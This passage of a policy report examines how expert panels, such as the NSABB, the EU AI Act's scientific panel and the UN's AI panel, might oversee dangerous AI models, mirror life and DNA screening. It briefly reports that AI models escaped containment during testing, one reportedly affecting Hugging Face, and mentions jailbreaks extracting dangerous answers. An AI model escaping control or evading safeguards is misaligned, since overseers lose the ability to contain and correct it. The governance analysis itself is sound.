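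Outsiders can't check how well the process works. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that the rules for exceptions are classified, so nobody outside knows which flaws agencies can withhold from review. It wanted every flaw to go through the process and every agency to apply the same criteria.

The government later released some figures in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, three short paragraphs from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had reconsidered from earlier years, which is mildly encouraging because it shows that agencies revisit old cases. But as the security newsletter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* pointed out, the government didn't reveal how many flaws it kept. The share it disclosed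 could therefore be about nine in ten if it kept four that year, or about one in ten if it kept 350.

The intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers repaired, so even the people voting can't learn whether disclosure protected anyone. Secrecy doesn't justify this omission. Publishing the number of flaws the agencies keep secret would be more sensitive, since it would hint at the scale of American hacking, but it wouldn't help anyone find a particular flaw.

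### Agreeing about mirror life before anyone could make it

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise it and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. The idea dates back to at least 1992, when a letter in *Science* urged anyone trying to synthesise life to consider the danger before starting (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*, to a National Academies workshop).

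In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, along with a much longer technical report. The group included synthetic biologists, immunologists and specialists in evolution. Some members had tried to create mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The group relied on published science and released its analysis, so other scientists could look for mistakes. It had no official power and held no formal vote, and members showed their agreement by signing.

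The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that nobody can make a mirror organism yet and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. A group of scientists called for a moratorium and a public debate, and meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to make mirror organisms.

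The most concrete decision came 19 months after the warning, when a footnote in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research banned federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping that work would require new legislation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends working on laws, treaties and international agreement at the same time, because each takes years.

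Scientists still disagree about research that might lead to a mirror organism. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could be useful in medicines, but learning to make more complicated ones could bring scientists closer to making a living mirror cell. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a dispute over where to draw the red lines and points to a *Nature* commentary on whether work on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. AI companies have the same difficulty with capability thresholds, because it is easier to agree on which disaster to avoid than on how close to it a developer may go.

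The many meetings also make the support look more independent than it is. The warning's authors organise discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies, publisher of *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), to hold the Washington workshop. The warning may still be right, but a panel of sceptics who had no part in writing it would test it better.

### How a panel can judge a secret without spreading it

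The mirror-life group could publish its analysis because nobody could act on it for years. A panel judging an AI model's answer about a known pathogen may not be free to publish, and every additional reader adds some risk. If each person who sees a hazardous document has a 1% chance of leaking it, through malice or carelessness, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three readers, 20% with 22 (the number who attended the WHO meeting) and 33% with 40.

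Security clearances let a panel see evidence that would otherwise stay inside the government. The NSABB received a classified briefing before its March 2012 vote. The Indonesian official and other foreign experts at the WHO meeting probably could not have attended that briefing. Clearances therefore tend to narrow a panel to citizens of one country who have time for vetting. They also make the panel's reasoning harder to follow. The NSABB published the arguments of both sides, but the public can't tell what the briefing contained or whether it changed anyone's vote.

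Summaries let more people take part. A virologist could tell the rest of the panel that a model's answer removes a serious obstacle for a trained scientist, without repeating the answer. A hospital doctor doesn't need the laboratory method to explain what patients would lose if the model refused similar questions. But the other members have to trust whoever wrote the summary, and a company summarising its own tests has reason to play down the worst results, so someone independent should compare the summary with the original.

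The NSABB first recommended in 2011 that the journals print the conclusions without the methods, which would also have been a kind of summary. The following March, both the majority and the minority of the board noted that there was no secure way to give the full details to people who needed them for public health, and that creating one raised difficult legal questions. Without one, anything withheld from an attacker is also withheld from laboratories that watch for new viruses.

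A small subgroup can study the original evidence and report to everyone else. The NSABB's charter allows this with as few as three members, and lets outside specialists advise without voting. The subgroup normally has to bring its advice to the full board for discussion rather than directly to an official. In AI, for example, SecureBio has already reviewed the unredacted chapter on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*.

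If only a few people decide, they may make a mistake that nobody else can catch. Had the NSABB left the decision on Fouchier's H5N1 paper to three of its 18 voting members, drawn at random, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that most of the three were dissenters from the full board's vote. They would then have given the opposite advice. Using two subgroups that work separately would cost more and increase the risk of a leak, but it would sometimes reveal such a disagreement.

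A panel can preserve some openness by deciding in advance what it will publish. The NSABB's charter requires public votes when the board reviews a recommendation, unless the meeting is closed, and an annual account of closed meetings. The new review body for risky biology must publish its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed. An AI panel could follow the same rules and, without helping attackers, publish the size of each majority, the dissenters' reasons in general terms and the number of requests for evidence that a company refused.

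### Why AI is harder to review

The H5N1 papers described finished experiments, so the journals could wait for months without the subject changing. AI developers release new models faster than a review of that length could finish. If a panel had started a 90-day review of Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the panel would still have been working when the company released Fable 5 in June. To keep up, an AI panel would have to reuse most of its conclusions about earlier models and concentrate on what had changed.

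In cybersecurity, the volume of flaws is also a problem. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process disclosed 39 flaws in a year. Anthropic's open-source scan rated 6,202 possible flaws high or critical, and a board that took ten minutes to review each one would need more than 1,000 hours. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google research showing that monthly disclosures from all sources rose from 5,045 flaws in January to 10,740 in August. An AI agent found one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure. Agencies have longer than that to state their position under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

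Attackers are known to have exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed this year, so a board wouldn't have to vote on most of them. It could set rules for ordinary cases, such as how long maintainers get to write a patch, and spend its meetings on the few flaws that threaten hospitals or power companies. An article featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that governments, software companies and infrastructure operators should coordinate disclosure instead of just reacting to each new flaw.

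An AI model is also harder to examine than a paper. The NSABB's members could read everything that Fouchier and Kawaoka proposed to publish. Nobody can read every answer a model might give, and after the review someone may find a jailbreak that makes it give more dangerous ones. A panel reviewing a model would need skilled testers and would have to judge whether they had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers.

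A journal can't take back a method that thousands of people have read, so the NSABB had to be right before publication. But a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. A panel could therefore allow a limited release and review it after a month, though it couldn't take back what users had already learned. This doesn't work for models that anyone can download, which are as hard to recall as a published paper.

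Agreement on restricting AI models is harder to reach than it was for mirror life because companies make money from the models. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, and the scientists who stopped trying to make them lost a research project. An AI developer would give up far more by withdrawing a model, and experts who tell it to do so can expect it to challenge their evidence.

The company also owns most of that evidence. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the agencies deciding what to do about a flaw already know about it. But Anthropic decides whom to tell about the flaws its models find, even though the government created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in June 2026. Anthropic also chose to let SecureBio read the unredacted chapter. In 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka had a strong reason to show their unpublished data and answer questions, because the journals were waiting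 for a decision. A developer whose model is already on sale has much less reason to answer a panel's questions.

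## What authority an expert panel should have

Some expert panels can only give advice, while others can stop a project. A developer whose model is already on sale can ignore a panel's questions unless a law or contract requires it to answer. It matters more who is accountable for a panel's mistakes when the panel has more power.

### Four kinds of standing

| Standing | What the decision-maker must do | Who answers for a mistake | Example |
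|---|---|---|---|
| Private adviser to a company | Nothing | The company, though the public may never learn what the experts advised | The experts who commented on Anthropic's biology classifier |
| Public adviser to a government | Usually nothing, but people can see when officials ignore published advice | The official who accepted or rejected the advice | The NSABB |
| Body that can raise a formal alert | Consider the alert by a deadline | The panel if it misses a danger, the official who wrongly dismisses an alert | The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act |
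| Body with a veto | Wait for the panel's consent | The panel and whoever appointed it | Ethics boards for research on people |

An advantage of private advice is that a company will show an unreleased model to people who have promised to keep quiet about it. But if the model later contributes to a disaster, the company can say that it consulted experts without revealing that they objected. Before they start, advisers could insist on the right to say publicly whether the company followed their advice.

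Public advice leaves a fuller record of the reasons for a decision. The NSABB published the arguments on both sides when it reversed its position on the H5N1 papers, so anyone could see what officials were agreeing to. The officials remained responsible for the decision, but they could also dismiss the advisers.

Companies can also set up their own body. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' version has no such overseer. It might still restrain a reckless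 member better than a private adviser could, since the member's rivals would be watching. But if all the members wanted a lax standard, no outside body could correct it.

Vetoes are common in medical research. American universities generally can't begin federally funded research on people until an ethics board approves it, and the university's leaders can't overrule a refusal. Each board must include at least one person who isn't a scientist and one from outside the institution. But a mistaken veto of a frontier model would affect millions of users, while a mistaken refusal by an ethics board affects relatively few people because the board usually judges one study at a time.

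A veto also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because voters can't remove a virologist who blocked a useful model or approved a dangerous one. If a minister can overrule the panel at will, the panel is only an adviser. One compromise is to let the minister overrule it only with published reasons, so that the minister takes the blame if the panel was right.

### How the EU's panel can raise an alert

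The EU's AI Act gives a panel of scientists a formal right to warn the regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selected 60 experts, most of whom work in universities, for two-year terms that began in June 2026. The panel's founding rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), bar members from working for an AI developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and require them to publish their interests. The rules don't specify how to treat a member whose employer tests models under an agreement with a developer, as METR and Apollo Research do.

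According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

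More than half of the members have to support an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Once it is complete, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has two weeks to begin formal measures or close the alert. The Office can ask the panel for more information. If the Office takes the alert further, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and require changes. In the most serious cases, it can fine the developer or have the model removed from the EU market.

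The panel can also ask for a developer's documents with the support of only a third of its members, or 20 of 60. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may read what the developer sends. This keeps trade secrets and dangerous details confidential, but the other members must rely on these colleagues' summary when they vote on an alert.

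It is odd that an alert needs more support than a request for documents, since an alert doesn't restrict a model by itself and the AI Office can close a mistaken one. The Commission set the higher threshold because an alert can have serious consequences for a developer. But if only ten members understood laboratory work and all ten were alarmed by a new model, they would have to persuade 21 colleagues from other fields before they could send a formal warning. A lower threshold, perhaps the same third of members required for a document request, would suit an early warning system better, though the panel would need to avoid sending so many alerts that officials stopped reading them.

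The rules also don't require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert. They require publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but don't explicitly mention alerts. An official could therefore dismiss a warning without the public knowing. Requiring the AI Office to publish a short explanation would add little work and would show whether the panel or the AI Office had misjudged the danger.

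### What the EU's panel has done so far

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers of investigation. But it didn't appoint the panel's members until ten months after that start date, so the panel couldn't raise an alert when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

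The Commission can request information without waiting for an alert. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect, including some about the safety and security of advanced models. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to further requests, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

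Some of those incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that aren't yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could investigate a model after it escaped, but would have less power to make a developer test it more safely beforehand.

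The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, where members discussed the scope of their initial work on subjects including cyber risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. There is no public record of a qualified alert from the panel so far. It has had influence more by advising than by raising alerts, suggesting good questions to an office that already had the power to ask them.

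Cybersecurity is better represented on the panel than biology. The Commission's list of the members' expertise includes cyber offence and developers' own security, but doesn't mention biology, medicine or public health. A few members have that background, including Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, who trained as doctors and work on biosecurity. The panel can hold a public hearing if at least three members ask for one, and could use it to hear from DNA suppliers, hospital staff and virologists who have no seat.

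National quotas made it harder to choose members of Europe's scientific panel on AI for their expertise. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) explains that member states insisted on at least one expert each and on reserving four-fifths of the seats for Europeans. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had someone ready for the job and wanted more specialists in advanced AI. The panel also needs people from laboratories and clinics for biological questions.

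### Two bodies that can only report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has wider political backing than the EU's panel but much less power. According to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), all 193 member states established it by resolution, and its 40 members come from different regions and disciplines. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive one in 2027. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Governments are meant to discuss its findings at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to open in Geneva the week after the preliminary report, but neither governments nor companies have to respond to them.

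The panel's subject is also very broad. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, culture and child safety as well as security. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* highlights some of the main warnings, including criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks and the danger that novices will use it for fraud and disinformation, but none about biological weapons. Someone setting a capability threshold for virology would need much more specific advice.

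The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on the dangers of general-purpose AI, so it is more useful for assessing them. The second main edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), has contributors from universities, think tanks and other research organisations. Fattahi (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that more than 30 countries backed it. The summary also reports that AI agents reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions and that 23% of the best-performing AI tools in biology had potential for misuse. The second figure matches the 13 of 57 tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated as high concern.

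The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's industry department points out. This probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to endorse it. A government can accept that AI agents do well in hacking competitions without promising to restrict those agents, but it would be slower to endorse a report that recommended a new law. The drawback is that a developer can also accept all the findings without changing what it does.

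Periodic reports also tend to lag behind new models. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Claude Mythos Preview. In July, the UN panel acknowledged a similar problem, warning, according to Xinhua, that governments may not get clear evidence until their chance to act has passed. Broad reports are better for giving governments a common starting point than for deciding what to do about a particular model.

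The three bodies are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. He is an obvious choice for each, but if all three reach the same conclusion, governments shouldn't treat their agreement as three independent checks of the evidence.

### Agreement without authority: the DNA screening letter

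In June 2026 an unusually wide group of people agreed on a mitigation and asked Congress to require it. In an open letter, reprinted in full in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), they proposed that DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, confirm that customers are legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. Makers of DNA synthesis machines would have the same duties.

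The biotechnology commission that advises Congress counted 69 signatories (NSCEB, 2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* names among them the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and the Nobel-winning protein designer David Baker. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, says in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that national security experts and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

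The signatories didn't have to agree about how dangerous AI is. In their letter, they call the evidence on present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed" and say that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. People who disagree about almost everything else could therefore sign it. Most of them also gave up little by agreeing. Many large suppliers already screen their orders, and the AI companies were asking for a law that would mainly regulate another industry. The same people would probably find it much harder to agree on a rule for withdrawing AI models.

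Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require screening of both orders and customers. It would also create a place to test biosecurity tools at NIST, the federal standards agency. The House has its own version, H.R. 10197.

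The letter asked Congress to act "this session". By 12 November neither bill had become law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* was urging sponsors to combine them and aim for early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again unless this one passes them by the first days of January 2027. Five months isn't long for American legislation, and the proposal may still pass, but nobody was required to explain why a measure with so much support had not yet passed.

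The White House acted first, issuing a narrower policy on 5 November that requires people who receive federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution can lose its funding for violations and become ineligible for up to five years.

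The letter probably deserves little credit for this, because the policy carries out an earlier executive order and arrived 15 months after that order's deadline. The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a future administration could revise the policy.

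Giving the signatories a formal way to raise an alert, or even a veto over AI models, wouldn't have closed this gap. A panel with power over developers has no power over DNA suppliers unless the law grants it, and only Congress can require every American supplier to screen orders. A legislature could promise to respond to a panel's recommendations. For example, its rules could require a committee to vote within a fixed time when an official scientific panel recommends a measure by a large majority. Members could still reject the measure, but they would have to do so publicly.

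### The democratic objection

A biologist can estimate the chance that an AI model will contribute to an epidemic, but that expertise gives the biologist no special right to decide how much risk other people should accept. A panel with a veto would make that decision for everyone, and even an advisory panel can make it without saying so by describing a risk as "acceptable" or "low".

Austin directs a similar objection at companies and officials. When Sam Altman defended accepting some bad outcomes in exchange for AI's benefits, Austin replied that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice". The same article criticises the private meetings behind the White House Accord and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In another poll, 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data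 centre construction.

These polls are good evidence that people want somebody other than the companies to set limits, but much weaker evidence about where the limits should be. A person can favour independent standards and still be annoyed when a classifier blocks a question about their child's infection. Few people answering a telephone survey have had a reason to think about where to set the limits, or a chance to question a doctor and a biosecurity specialist about it.

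A citizens' assembly is designed to give people that chance. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed one for AI in Noema magazine in September 2026. In a typical assembly, organisers choose people by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and interested groups, question them, discuss the issue over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland convened an assembly with 99 citizens in 2016. Its recommendations on abortion went to a parliamentary committee and led to a 2018 referendum in which voters changed the constitution.

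A citizens' assembly on AI could be asked to set a risk limit instead of judging a particular model. Suppose it decided that the yearly chance of an epidemic that began with help from AI should be at most one in 10,000. A panel of experts would then estimate the risk from all the models in use. Their median estimate might be one in 20,000, half the limit, while a quarter of them put the risk above one in 2,000, more than five times the limit. In that case the limit alone wouldn't settle what to do. The assembly would also have to decide how much expert disagreement to tolerate, and how much lost research and medical help to accept in exchange for a lower risk.

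Elected legislatures have a stronger claim to make binding decisions than assemblies chosen by lottery. They can pass laws, spend money and compel companies to hand over evidence. Voters can also remove legislators afterwards, but not assembly members, who return to their ordinary lives when the assembly ends. But legislators depend on donors and parties, and may avoid a question if either answer would lose them votes. The Irish example suggests that an assembly can work through a difficult choice, and elected politicians and voters can then decide what to do with the result.

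Many specialists would reply that questions about AI and biology are too technical for either. A hundred randomly chosen citizens can't judge how far a test on harmless viruses is from designing a dangerous one. They also depend on whoever briefs them. An organiser who invited three worried virologists and no working clinicians could influence the outcome without saying anything false. And some decisions, like the one behind the June shutdown, can't wait for an assembly that meets over several weekends.

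These are good reasons to have specialists estimate the risk and apply the limit, but not to let them choose it. People who can't design an aircraft can still have a view on how safe flying should be. In practice, though, estimating the risk and choosing the limit overlap. Experts have to decide which harms to count, which studies to trust and how to combine their estimates, and those choices can determine whether a model falls above or below the limit. An assembly or a legislature should therefore see the individual estimates and the minority's reasons as well as the panel's summary.

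An expert panel should probably have the authority to force a decision but not to make it. It could have the right to see a developer's evidence, to raise an alert even if only a minority of its members support it, and to receive a published answer by a deadline. An elected body would set the risk limit in advance, and a named official would apply it to each model and be accountable for the result. In an emergency, the official could act first and explain within days.

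### What happens beyond the border

An epidemic or a computer worm can reach people who had no vote in the country that approved the model. According to the UN panel's report, American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so most people have no say in the laws those companies follow at home.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. But governments have yet to agree on a text, and much depends on what "independent checks" means. It could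 mean a panel that can demand evidence from any developer, or an auditor that each company chooses.

The EU wants a global agreement too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials see a better chance of one since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and are pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Several organisations have also asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Any of these could give an expert panel access to evidence from more than one country, but a veto is unlikely soon because governments rarely let outsiders block a technology they consider vital to their security.

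A rule in a large market can spread abroad without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States required screening from every company selling DNA to American customers, foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep that business. The EU's power to remove an AI model from its market could have a similar effect, because a developer might prefer to fix the model everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version. This lets one country's panel influence companies abroad, but it also means people in smaller countries live with standards set by larger ones.

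Market power is much less effective for models that anyone can download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that a developer can't recall such a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Licence terms that forbid misuse are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release that way.

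The case for giving an expert panel a veto is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, but the panel can reverse a mistaken refusal after more testing. A country could reasonably require a panel's consent before a developer publishes the weights of its most capable models and rely on alerts for the rest. This requirement would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on downloadable models, including many in poorer countries.

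The veto would still apply only in the panel's own country. If a developer elsewhere published an equally capable model, people everywhere could download it, and the panel would have delayed the danger without preventing it. The delay could still be valuable. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that downloadable models were between five and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and the gap has probably narrowed since. A panel that raised an alert about a closed model could also estimate when a downloadable equivalent would appear, which would give hospitals a deadline for patching their systems and Congress a deadline for requiring DNA screening.
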